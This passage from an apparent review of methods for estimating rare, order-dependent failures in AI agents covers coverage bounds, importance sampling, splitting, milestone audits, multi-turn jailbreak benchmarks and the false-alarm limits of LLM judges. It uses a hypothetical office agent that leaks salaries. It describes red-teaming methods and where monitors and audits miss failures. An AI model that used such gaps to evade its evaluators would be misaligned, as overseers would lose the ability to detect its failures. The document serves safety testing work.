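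Evidence from software other than AI is mixed. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of choosing inputs for 197 programs that run in a text terminal, such as file managers and system monitors. Each run lasted ten minutes. A few of the programs were interfaces to AI coding agents, but the tests were designed to detect crashes in the interface, not bad behavior by a model.

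| How the tester chose inputs | Line coverage | Runs with a genuine crash | Genuine crashes per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.4% | 15.2% | 0.19 |
| A language model chose each input | 26.4% | 8.1% | 2.41 |
| A language model also set up the program's launch | 30.4% | 9.0% | 2.57 |
| A language model wrote test scenarios first | 26.6% | 4.1% | 1.42 |

The methods differed by only four percentage points in line coverage but almost fourfold in the share of runs with a crash. The method with the highest coverage found crashes in fewer runs than random input did. Peng and colleagues describe the relationship between coverage and faults as "essentially flat", but give no correlation coefficient. They say earlier studies of command-line and graphical programs generally found that higher coverage was associated with more faults.

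The design of the experiment may have hidden part of the relationship between coverage and crashes. After each crash, the tester had to restart the program from the first screen, so runs that found crashes had less opportunity to reach new code. Half of the genuine crashes took five inputs or fewer, so a tester could find them without exploring much of the program. Failures that need many events in a certain order might depend more on coverage. The line coverage figures also exclude programs written in Go, while the crash figures include them.

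These studies support using coverage of a relevant list to identify situations the tests missed, and where they therefore can't have found failures. But high coverage shows only that the agent has been in the listed situations. How many failures that reveals depends on the judge, the number of repeats and whether the list describes what causes the failures.

### What a covered fraction can certify

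*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) proves that testing and repairing 96% of the situations on a list doesn't guarantee that the worst remaining failure will be at most 4% as bad as before. Process reward models are AI models that score each step of a written solution. Shihab and Afrin searched for changes that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score, and used MAP-Elites to keep the worst example in each cell of a grid.

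They distinguish three kinds of coverage that a report could easily confuse. A cell can count as covered because the search tried something there, because it found a failure there, or because someone has established an upper limit on how severe any failure in that cell can be. Only an upper limit supports a guarantee. Let ρ be the share of cells where severity is known to be at most ε, and let W be the greatest severity in the remaining cells. Then

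- at most a share 1 − ρ of all cells can have a severity above ε
- the average severity over all cells is at most ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × W

Neither statement limits W. One uncovered cell can contain the worst failure of all, however close ρ is to 1.

They illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity from 0 to 1. Whenever the search reached a cell, they reduced its severity to 0.017. The worst remaining severity was 0.95 at both 55% and 82% coverage. At 96% it was 0.62, although the formula limits the average to about 0.04. With only one cell left to reach, the worst severity was still 0.15.

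For the office agent, the cells could be the 6,840 ordered triples of actions. If a tester could guarantee that 96% of them were safe, any of the remaining 274 could still be the salary leak. Running every triple once without a failure would not guarantee even that 96% are safe.

To limit the worst case, a tester needs to know how similar the untested cases are to the tested ones. Shihab and Afrin prove that if every tested case has a severity of at most ε, then the severity of any case is at most

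ε + L × r

Here r is the greatest distance from any possible case to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. They tried the formula on a real scoring model with a grid of 25 cells, using estimated values for ε and L, so the result is an illustration and not a guarantee. The limit was 0.48 with either 5 or 20 cells tested. It fell to 0.02 only when they tested all 25, because until then at least one cell was a full step away from the nearest tested cell.

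Order-dependent failures make L large. Suppose the distance between two scripts is the number of swaps of neighboring actions needed to turn one into the other. The scripts B, A, C and A, B, C are one swap apart, but the first is harmless (severity 0) and the second leaks the salaries (severity 1), so L is at least 1. Any untested order is at least one swap away from the nearest tested order, so r is also at least 1, and the formula gives a limit of 1 or more. Since the highest possible severity is 1, the tester would have to run every order before they could use the formula to rule out anything.

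## How can testers estimate a failure rate too low to sample directly?

A tester who can't rule out a failure may still be able to show that it is rare. Random sampling does this well for common failures, but its cost rises quickly as the rate falls. Suppose the true rate p is 1 in 10,000 and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, meaning that the estimate typically misses the true rate by about a tenth. The number of runs needed is

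(1 − p) / (p × 0.1²) ≈ 1,000,000

Anthropic's large audit, by comparison, had about 4,100 sessions per model.

An adversarial search finds failures in far fewer runs than direct sampling, but it favors situations likely to cause them, so the share of its runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate. An exact binomial interval around that share doesn't fix this, because it applies only to the situations the tester chose. The aircraft searches did weight failures by their probability, but they looked for the single most likely failure path, while a failure rate adds up the probabilities of all such paths.

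### Correcting for a biased choice of trajectories

*Importance sampling* lets a tester run suspicious trajectories more often than they occur in real use and correct the estimate afterward. Suppose that one office worker in 1,000 opens a session by asking for the average salary. The agent leaks salaries in one in ten of those sessions and never in others, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester runs 1,000 sessions, opens half of them with the salary request, and sees 50 leaks. The uncorrected leak rate is 5%, which is 500 times the true rate.

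But the tester can correct for this oversampling. The request opened half of the test sessions instead of one in 1,000, so each leak gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The corrected estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is about 14%, and direct sampling would need about 526,000 runs to match that.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out the general formula for language models. For N sampled trajectories x,

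estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ f(x) × p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the trajectory's probability in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the tester changes only the inputs, the probabilities of the target's replies appear in both p and q and cancel out. The tester then needs only the probability of each input in the test and in real use, though these are hard to estimate for free text. If the tester uses a method that changes the target's replies, they also need the target's word probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models may not have.

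Because the weights multiply, they can grow quickly over a long session. If a test makes each of ten steps half as likely as in real use, a trajectory made of those steps has a weight of 2^10 = 1,024. One failure on such a trajectory can determine the whole estimate.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the office agent has a second leak. One worker in 1,000 starts by forwarding a payroll email, and the agent passes the figures on in 30% of those sessions. The true combined rate of the two leaks is now 4 in 10,000. The tester doesn't suspect the second leak, and only one test session in 100,000 opens with a payroll email.

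In 1,000 test sessions, the chance of seeing the second leak is about 0.3%. In nearly every campaign, the estimate will therefore be about 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate. In the rare campaign where the second leak appears, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%. The formula is still correct on average over many campaigns, but that doesn't help a tester who runs only one. If the test never opens a session with a payroll email, the estimate is too low even on average.

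*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two samplers set up to produce highly toxic stories from a small story-writing model. Both estimated the rate of such stories to within 8%. The researchers then lowered the toxicity threshold so that milder stories also counted, and reused the same samples. The estimates should have risen to 2.9 in 10,000, but they were 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000 because the samplers had concentrated on stories that met the original definition.

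One of the two samplers, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), shifts the target model's internal activity in a direction that makes harmful replies more likely. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, it can use the shifted model for only the opening of a reply and the original model for the rest. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for harmful replies with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But it requires examples of the harmful behavior first.

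Testers can't reliably tell from the results whether the sampler has missed a kind of failure. They often check whether a few large weights dominate the estimate, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a path that never appeared in the sample has no weight. The observed weights can therefore look steady even when the sampler is missing most of the failures.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues' method trains an altered copy of the target to fail more often, then applies importance weights to the copy's replies to correct for the alteration. During training, a *surrogate*, an intermediate signal that exists even when no failure has occurred, pushes the copy toward the failure. A competing penalty keeps the copy's word choices close to the original's, so that it doesn't settle on a few odd routes to failure that the original would almost never take.

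The researchers tested the method on single replies from two small models, GPT-2 Small (up to 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words) and Gemma-2 (10 tokens). In most tests, the "failure" was the appearance of a particular token rather than a safety problem. This let them calculate reliable reference rates down to about one in a billion, because the model assigns the token a probability at every step, whether or not it appears.

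They then asked how many replies a tester would need for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. For rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 replies and direct sampling needed 92 million. Training the copy takes a lot of computing time, but even with training included, the method used about 950 times less than direct sampling.

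The closest test to an order-dependent failure looked for the words "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, with gaps allowed, in a ten-token reply, which has a probability of 1.25 in a million. Iterative Unalignment needed 1,152 replies, compared with 2.4 million for direct sampling, and took 35 times less computing time, including training. When the three words could appear in any order, it took only 11 times less, because the altered copy had to keep every order likely enough. For "the", "was" and "and" in order, which occur in 0.26% of replies, training made the method take about 59 times as much computing time as direct sampling.

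In the ordered tests, the surrogate rewarded whichever required word came next, so the researchers had to know the whole sequence in advance. For more complex failures, Yang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate could reward a necessary condition. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could reward any delete command. Harmless delete commands would waste some samples, which is tolerable. It would be worse if the surrogate did not reward a particular method of deleting data, because the copy might never learn to use that method.

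### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

*Splitting* leaves the target's behavior unchanged. The tester runs many sessions part of the way, makes copies of those that have come closest to a failure, and continues each copy with fresh randomness. The failure rate is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level)

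Suppose a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs is divided into four levels, each reached from the one before with probability 0.1. With n independent partial runs per level, the relative variance (the square of the relative error) at each level is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × n) = 9/n. These add up to a relative variance of about 36/n for the overall estimate. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so n = 3,600, and the four levels need 14,400 partial runs in total. Direct sampling would need a million complete runs. For a relative error of 50%, the four levels need 576 partial runs, and direct sampling needs 40,000 complete ones.

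This ideal case assumes that the tester can recognize each level and that the runs are independent, even though many are copies of the same few sessions.

Weighted Ensemble is a version of splitting that keeps some of the less promising sessions too. It came from molecular simulation, and Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted it to language models. For the office agent, it could work like this:

1. Start 1,000 sessions, each with a weight of 0.001.
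2. Pause them after a few steps and group them by an intermediate signal. Suppose 20 sessions have opened the salary spreadsheet and 980 haven't.
3. Draw 500 sessions from each group, with repeats where needed. The first group's total weight of 0.02 is now spread over 500 sessions, giving each 0.00004. The second group's sessions get 0.00196 each.
4. Continue all 1,000 sessions, and pause and regroup as often as desired.
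5. Add up the weights of the sessions that end in a failure.

If 30 sessions from the first group end in a leak and none from the second do, the estimated leak rate is 30 × 0.00004 = 0.12%, not 3%. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary sessions would produce about one leak. But the 500 copies were copied from only 20 sessions, so if the leak depends on how a worker phrased the first request, the tester has tried at most 20 phrasings.

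The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the sessions, and the tester can reuse the same samples if the definition of failure changes. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, Weighted Ensemble's estimates from the reused samples stayed within 14% of the reference.

Engineers also use a related method called *subset simulation*. It discards the cases that score below a threshold, makes small random changes to the rest, and rejects any change that brings a case's score back below the threshold. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), this method clearly outperformed direct sampling on a problem where the score rose steadily toward the failure.

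### How much do the 2026 versions save?

The savings on language models range from a factor of two to thousands. The table compares the main results of three methods.

| Method | Target | What the test scored | Reference rate | Saving over direct sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | TinyStories-33M | One short story | 1.24 in 100,000 | 2.2 times fewer samples, at best | Typical error 1.6 times the rate, with 14,336 samples |
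| Iterative Unalignment, single token | GPT-2 Small | One reply of 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | About 950 times less computing time | Within a factor of ten in 95% of estimates |
| Iterative Unalignment, three words in order | GPT-2 Small | One reply of 10 tokens | 1.25 in a million | 35 times less computing time | Within a factor of ten in 95% of estimates |
| SCARCE | Llama-3.1-8B | Single turns from recorded 20-turn dialogues | 5 to 25 in 100,000 at the lowest setting | Calculated, not measured | 2.6% from references that are themselves uncertain by 27.9% |

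Weighted Ensemble's improvement over direct sampling is far below the ideal. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, splitting with five levels, each with a probability of 0.1, should need over 400 times fewer runs than direct sampling. The actual factor was 2.2, so a 10% error would take about 3.7 million stories instead of 8.1 million. The reference rate is also rough because it is based on about 13 toxic stories among more than a million.

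Liu, Didier and colleagues also tested Weighted Ensemble on larger models. For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%, and were closer than those of the two samplers that had missed the milder stories. But the rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so directly sampling the same number of replies, 1,024, would also have produced roughly 3 to 39 failures.

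*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to attacks on a chatbot. The researchers recorded 2,016 dialogues of 20 turns each, in which one model tried to get forbidden content from another. A third model judged the replies, and SCARCE used that judge's internal activity to score how close each reply was to a failure.

The recorded attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases at a given turn. To get a rare failure rate, the researchers assumed that only one user in 1,000 is an attacker and multiplied by 0.001. They concede that this simple scaling doesn't model how users behave. SCARCE also needs labeled failures to correct its estimates. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack and kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42%, but a new correction brought it down to 2.9%.

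The paper proves that, if its assumptions hold, SCARCE's estimate is at most 20 times the true failure rate, with 95% confidence. A safety tester would worry more about an estimate that is too low, and the theorem doesn't limit how low the estimate can be.

None of the three methods has been shown to estimate the failure rate of whole conversations. Weighted Ensemble and Iterative Unalignment worked within single replies. SCARCE used long dialogues, but it estimated a rate for each turn and did not continue any dialogue from an intermediate point. For agents, a tester would also need to save and restore files and accounts for thousands of copies, which none of these experiments required.

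### Audits that start from prepared milestones

A tester can start an agent partway to a failure instead of waiting for it to get there. *Milestone audits*, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024, divide a dangerous task into steps that must happen in order. The tester prepares a suitable starting state for each step and runs the agent from it a few times. If the agent fails in every run, the result is called a "clean sheet".

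Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) write in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the strength of a clean sheet as evidence depends on what happens after a failed try. Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent gets 100 tries in total, each with a 1% chance of passing a milestone.

If a failed try erases all progress, the agent needs three successes in a row. Such a streak can start at any of 98 tries, so the chance of completing the task is at most

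98 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.01%

If the agent keeps its progress, any three successes are enough. The chance of getting at least three in 100 tries is

1 − 0.366 − 0.370 − 0.185 ≈ 7.9%

where the subtracted numbers are the chances of zero, one and two successes. The agent is equally capable at every step in both cases, but keeping progress makes completion about 800 times as likely. An office agent that loses its notes after each session is closer to the first case, and one with a permanent notes file is closer to the second.

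Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published audit of two Gemini 1.0 models, which failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From these results, they calculated with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing the task would stay at or below 1% for up to 185 tries if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if progress is kept. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million tries at a four-milestone task, a tester would need about 1,200 failed runs if failures erase progress and 16 million if they don't.

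Many real tasks fall in between, because they save progress at some points and not at others. When the agent seldom passes a milestone and is very unlikely to finish the whole task, the best audit uses almost all its runs on stretches the agent is still unlikely to complete within its allotted tries, and few on stretches so short that the agent will almost certainly complete them eventually.

These calculations are valid only if an agent's chance of success in real use is never higher than in the audit, whatever has happened before. This assumption could easily be false, because an agent that reached a milestone by itself may have useful information that the prepared state lacks, or it could find a route that skips a milestone. The paper cites a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues that found milestone methods can underestimate success on the whole task.

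Successes can also have a common cause. Suppose the agent has found a password that opens everything in 1% of campaigns, and always fails in the rest. An audit that uses a fresh campaign for every run would find a 1% chance of success at each milestone. For a task with two milestones and two tries, multiplying those chances gives 0.01%, but the true chance of completion is 1%.

### When the last step gives no warning

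Splitting and Iterative Unalignment both require a signal that rises before the failure, and milestone audits require a list of steps. The ideal signal would be the probability that a partial trajectory will end in failure. But as Yang and colleagues point out, this probability is the failure rate at the start of a session, so a tester who could calculate it would not need the method.

Weighted Ensemble can use the judge's score of the trajectory so far as a substitute, but in the toxic-story test this version needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, because an unfinished story can look harmless even if it later turns toxic. With randomly assigned groups, Weighted Ensemble needed more than five times as many, and 91% of its estimates were zero. The versions that beat direct sampling used the target's internal activity early in the story and switched to the judge's score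 later.

A score can also work in one setting and fail in another. One of SCARCE's best scores for image recognition was off by 57% on average when the researchers used it for dialogues. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes a simple mathematical example in which the score misleads subset simulation. The score first rises in one direction, so the surviving samples move that way, but the most likely failures lie in the other direction. The method finds some failures and stops with an estimate that is far too low. Over 100 repeats, the estimates fell into two clusters, so a tester who ran it only once could easily have missed the problem.

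A signal can fail in the same way when the outcome depends on the order of events. In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated machine that breaks down only if four components fail in a particular order, with some repairs in between. More than 318 million direct runs gave a reference probability of about 5 in 10 million. The researchers then tested each method with 50,000 runs. Direct sampling produced no breakdowns, and neither did splitting with a signal that recorded which components had failed but not how long the others had left. All five versions of a signal that included the timing gave estimates between 3 and 9 in 10 million, with confidence intervals that contained the reference probability. Dengler and colleagues designed the example to highlight their method's strengths, so the size of the advantage may not be typical.

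The office agent has a similar problem if the signal counts how many of the requests A, B and C have occurred. After two requests, the signal gives the session B, A the same score as A, B, although only A, B can leak salaries on the next request. Half of the copies may therefore go to sessions that are further from a leak than their scores indicate.

If the signal stops one step short of the failure, splitting can help only up to that step. Suppose a rate of 1 in 10,000 consists of an early stage that the tester can recognize, with a probability of 0.1, and a final stage with a probability of 0.001 and no warning. Even with the best division of the budget, a 10% relative error takes

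(√9 + √999)² / 0.01 ≈ 120,000

partial runs, eight times as many as with four visible levels, and over 90% of them go to the final stage. If there is no warning at any stage, the tester has nothing to split on and is back to a million complete runs.

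## Which strategy is most likely to find a rare, order-dependent failure?

No one appears to have compared random sampling, ordering coverage, tree search and adaptive search on the same AI system, with the same budget, to see which finds an order-dependent failure first. The odds can be calculated exactly for the office agent, but experiments on real systems show where that calculation is too optimistic.

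### The odds on the office agent

The tester has 20 actions and ten steps. Suppose a failure needs d different events in a particular order, with anything in between, and always occurs when they come in that order. If the tester picks every action at random, each step has a 1 in 20 chance of supplying the next event that the failure needs. A run triggers the failure if at least d of its ten steps do so, which has the probability

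Σ (10 choose j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(10−j), summed from j = d to 10

The chance of seeing the failure in a single run is 1.15% if it requires three events, as in the salary leak, and 0.0064% if it requires five, which makes it about 180 times rarer. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a tester needs 259 runs with three events and about 47,000 with five.

The tester needs fewer runs if no action repeats within a run. Each run then contains 120 of the 6,840 ordered triples and 252 of the 1,860,480 ordered sets of five, so the same 95% chance takes 170 runs for three events and about 22,000 for five. However, such runs can't find a failure that needs a repeated event.

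For three events, covering every ordering takes at least 57 ten-step tests, and about 500 are enough. For five, the minimum rises to 1,860,480 / 252, or 7,383. Real constructions need more because different tests inevitably cover some of the same orderings, and the greedy argument guarantees only that about 107,000 tests are enough. Running 107,000 would take more than twice as much testing as giving random runs a 95% chance of finding one particular failure. However, the array would expose every failure that depends on the order of five events, while the random runs might find one and miss another.

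The tester also has to guess how many events must occur in a particular order to trigger the failure. An array of 500 tests that covers every three-event order contains at most 7% of the five-event orders, so it would probably miss a failure that needs five events in order.

### What an intermediate signal is worth

Now suppose the tester can see after each step how many of the required events have occurred in order, and can return to the furthest point reached. At up to 20 tries per event, as in the tree search example, finding all five takes at most 100 single-step tries. If the tester has to replay the session from the beginning for each try, the total is at most 300 steps, compared with 470,000 for the 47,000 random runs.

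Most real signals would register only some of the events that lead to the failure. The table assumes that the signal registers the first few of five events and that the tester then chooses the rest of the ten steps at random.

| Events the signal shows | Single-step tries to get that far, at most | Random continuations for a 95% chance of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47,000 |
| First | 20 | 4,700 |
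| First two | 40 | 517 |
| First three | 60 | 66 |
| First four | 80 | 10 |

Each additional event that the signal shows reduces the remaining work by a factor of roughly seven to ten. A tester who can see only that salaries have entered the session saves about 90% of the runs. Splitting with several visible levels works for the same reason.

Without a signal, this advantage disappears, and a systematic search can be worse than a random one. There are 20^5 = 3.2 million scripts of five actions, and a tester who tries them in a fixed order will go through 1.6 million on average before reaching the one that fails. About one in 15,700 random ten-step runs triggers the same failure, because the five actions can be placed in ten steps in 252 ways.

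### When the right order fails one time in ten

If the right order causes the failure only one time in ten, a covering array has to include each order 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The table shows how much testing each strategy needs to reach that chance. Where the right order always causes the failure, the array's figures are for certain detection instead of a 95% chance.

| Strategy | 3 events, always fails | 5 events, always fails | 3 events, fails 1 in 10 | 5 events, fails 1 in 10 |
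|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs, repeats allowed | 259 | 47,000 | 2,600 | 470,000 |
| Random runs, ten different actions | 170 | 22,000 | 1,700 | 221,000 |
| Every order covered, lower bound | 57 | 7,383 | 1,653 | 214,000 |
| Search with a perfect signal, single-step tries | 60 | 100 | 88 | 128 |

The need for repetition removes almost all of the array's advantage over random runs of ten different actions, even if an array as small as the lower bound exists. The same is true for tests that use all 20 actions.

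The search with a signal still does well, but the last row applies only if the chance of failure depends on the final step. Suppose the leak depends instead on how the agent worded the notes at step two. If the saved copy of the session contains harmless wording, as it would nine times in ten, repeating the last step will never reveal the leak. Replaying the whole five-step sequence 29 times avoids this problem and takes only 145 steps.

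A campaign of 4,100 random runs, about the number of sessions per model in Anthropic's audit, would have a 99% chance of finding the three-event failure even if it occurs one time in ten. For the five-event failure, the chance would be 3%, or 5% with ten different actions per run. To find a failure that depends on that many events, the tester needs a signal or some idea of which events matter.

### Equal budgets on ordinary software

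The closest real comparison comes from concurrent programs. *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, by Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, compares five scheduling methods on 49 programs with known bugs. For almost all of the programs, each method could try up to 100,000 schedules. The table shows how many bugs each method found.

| Method | How it chooses the order of threads | Bugs found |
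|---|---|---|
| PCT, depth 3 | Random priorities with two random changes | 48 |
| Delay bounding | Few departures from a default order | 45 |
| Random | Any available thread at each step | 43 |
| Preemption bounding | Few interruptions of a running thread | 38 |
| Depth-first search | All orders, one after another | 33 |

Depth-first search came last, which fits the calculation for a systematic search without a signal. It varies the end of a schedule before changing the beginning, so it can use the whole budget on closely related orders. Random scheduling did better than Thomson and colleagues expected, and they recommend it as a baseline for all new methods.

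PCT found every bug that the others found, plus three more. But in the *Fray* comparison, PCT reported fewer bugs than random choice, so it doesn't lead on every collection of programs. Many of the 49 bugs were also easy to find. Eighteen of them appeared in at least half of the random runs, so they can't show which method is better at finding rare bugs.

It also matters whether other events may come between the ordered ones. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues, 2022) compared choosing a small set of tests at random, choosing them to cover as many ordered combinations of events as possible with other events allowed in between, and choosing them to cover as many consecutive combinations as possible.

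One study compared random tests with two methods that aim to cover different orders of events, one allowing gaps between the events and the other requiring them to be consecutive. It used a simple communication protocol with artificial bugs that occur only when certain events follow each other directly. For the rarest of these bugs, the chance of detection was 6.7% with random tests, 9.1% with the method that allowed gaps and 21.6% with the method that required consecutive events. When gaps were allowed, ten random tests already covered about 117 of the protocol's 121 ordered pairs, so a method aimed at those pairs could add little coverage.

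The result was different for a real bug in Moodle, a learning platform. The bug appears if a student attempts a quiz after a teacher has begun adding a question but before the teacher submits it. Other events in between make no difference. Random tests had a 37.2% chance of detecting the bug, compared with 51.2% for tests covering consecutive events and 98.6% for tests that allowed gaps between events. Choosing the right coverage criterion therefore requires some idea of how the failure works, which is often unknown for conversations.

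### How do search methods for conversations compare?

Published success rates for adaptive testers are hard to compare because the testers had different budgets and judges. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five automated methods for finding forbidden replies in multi-turn conversations, using 159 harmful requests and four target models from 2024 and 2025. In one setting, each method kept its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. In the other, each method had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts, and a success counted only if three judges agreed.

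The ranking changed considerably. On GPT-5, the method with the second-highest success rate in its original setting fell from 71% to 8% and came last. The method that had been last fell only from 24% to 18% and came second. Most of the drop from 71% to 8% came from the change in judging. Requiring all three judges to agree lowered the rate to 12% even with the original budget.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped individual components between methods. The component that writes the messages made the most difference. Flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop, brought only moderate gains. Similarly, trees accounted for only about a quarter of DialTree's improvement in training. Flow control is the part of these methods most like tree search, so writing good messages seems to matter more than choosing well where to continue. But the benchmark counts how many requests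 lead to any failure, so a search method could add little to that count and still be essential for finding a failure that needs five events in order.

The ranking of strategies can change with the budget, even when the judge stays the same. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied searches in which language models improve computer programs step by step. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty. Luck can also affect the ranking, since the whole apparent advantage of one version of Go-Explore came from a single random seed. Bhatt and colleagues also list results for manual testing and random fuzzing beside their own, but they took those typical figures from the literature and didn't run the experiments themselves.

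### STELLAR compares search with random and combinatorial tests

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compares strategies directly, but only for single messages. It describes each test by features such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors, which a language model turns into a message. The search starts with 20 random combinations of features, then repeatedly mixes and alters the ones whose replies a judge scores worst, to try to find even worse ones. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1, so the scores can guide the search even before a reply counts as a failure.

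The researchers compared STELLAR with random combinations, a set of tests that covers combinations of any four features, and ASTRAL, an existing tool that works through a table of feature combinations. In a safety test of six models, each method had two hours per model, and the researchers averaged six runs. STELLAR's share of failing tests ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B, on average 2.2 times the share for the best alternative. Covering combinations of four features worked about as well as choosing combinations at random. In a second test, on car navigation assistants, STELLAR's share was on average 2.5 times that of the best alternative.

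Finding more failures did not mean finding more kinds of failure. The researchers grouped all the failures by similarity and counted how many groups each method reached. In the safety test, random search reached more groups than STELLAR on four of the six models and tied on a fifth. With DeepSeek-V3, random search reached 89% of the groups and STELLAR 79%. STELLAR reached more only on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to make fail, with 98% against 96%. Even there, more than a quarter of STELLAR's tests produced failures, so the experiment shows how to collect common failures quickly but provides little evidence about rare ones.

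The judge may also have inflated STELLAR's lead. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, guided the search and gave the final verdicts. Its F1 score in the safety test was 0.79, where 1 would mean that it flagged every failure and nothing else. If the judge wrongly gives a harmless reply a bad score, STELLAR's search treats that reply as a success and produces more like it, whereas random search doesn't build on earlier results. Sorokin and colleagues checked the judge on replies from an existing collection, which doesn't show how often it was wrong about the replies that STELLAR's search favored.

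A graded score can also help in other settings. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched 12,016 possible inputs for ones that cause large errors in a model that predicts how an environment will change. With 64 queries per search, random choice reached the failure threshold in 10.9% of searches, and two guided methods reached it in 40.6% and 54.7%. The difference between the two guided methods could be due to chance.

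### AdaT² adapts its tests to an agent's rules

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer service agents over several turns. It first holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". It then writes tests for these rules. Some tests also apply one of 91 general changes, such as leaving out a required detail.

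In one case, the 126 rules and 91 changes formed 11,466 pairs, but the budget allowed at most 400 attempts. AdaT² therefore picks rules unlike those it has already used, and learns from earlier attempts which changes tend to produce usable tests. It does this learning with a bandit algorithm, which balances using options that have worked well with trying options it has rarely used.

The researchers planted eight faults in an airline agent's rules and eight in a retail agent's. The table shows how many each set of tests detected.

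| Method | Airline tests | Airline faults found | Retail tests | Retail faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300 | 8 of 8 | 276 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval, an earlier method | 90 | 5 of 8 | 83 | 2 of 8 |
| A language model writing tests directly | 126 | 6 of 8 | 83 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² found the most faults but also had two to three times as many tests, so the table doesn't show that its individual tests were better. Comparing it with random selection of pairs isolates the effect of adaptation. To write 50 usable tests for the airline agent, AdaT² needed 52 attempts on average, and random selection needed about 75. The resulting tests were valid about equally often, and AdaT²'s tests covered about three more of the agent's rules. Adaptation mainly reduced the number of attempts that produced no test.

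The selection method even works slightly against finding failures. It gives full credit for a test that the agent passes and none for a test that it fails, because a failed test may contain a mistake. Lin and colleagues accept this drawback because they assume that the agent usually follows its rules. They still found faults. Across four unmodified agents, an expert confirmed 12 of the 15 failures that the judge reported in valid tests, and 10 of those 12 came from tests with a general change.

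Some of the rules depend on earlier events. For example, a banking agent may raise a card's daily limit only once in 24 hours, so it should refuse a second increase within that period. AdaT² can test such a rule if the agent mentions it. A failure like the salary leak is harder to find this way, because the agent is unlikely to state in any single reply a rule about the order in which the notes and the salaries may enter the session.

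### Judge errors swamp rare findings

All of these strategies rely on a judge, and even a low false-alarm rate can hide a rare failure. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also flags 1% of harmless runs. The table shows the result for a million runs.

| True failure rate | Real failures | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
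| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

If the failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a person would have to read about 100 flagged transcripts to find one real failure. A campaign of 4,100 runs would produce about 41 false alarms and probably no real failures. A strategy that makes the failure more common during testing therefore raises both the chance of finding it and the share of flags that are real.

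*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with 21 AI judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. On a collection of test cases, only 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags (0.6%) were correct. The team then rewrote the judges' instructions to focus on clear failures, chose a suitable model for each judge, and in most cases required several runs of the same judge to agree. After that, 43 of 88 flags (49%) were correct.

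Requiring repeated runs of a judge to agree works well if the judge's errors are independent. Two runs would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%. If each run catches 90% of real failures, both runs together would catch 81%. At a true failure rate of 0.01%, about 45% of the flags would be real. But a judge may misread the same transcript in the same way every time. If half of its false alarms recur on every run, the false alarm rate can't fall below 0.5%, and at least 98% of the flags will be false.

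The stricter judges still caught all 570 severe failures that Rohlfs and colleagues had prepared as a check, but those examples were deliberately unambiguous. Many of the judges are also given only one reply, without the conversation before it, so they could not detect a failure that depends on an earlier turn.

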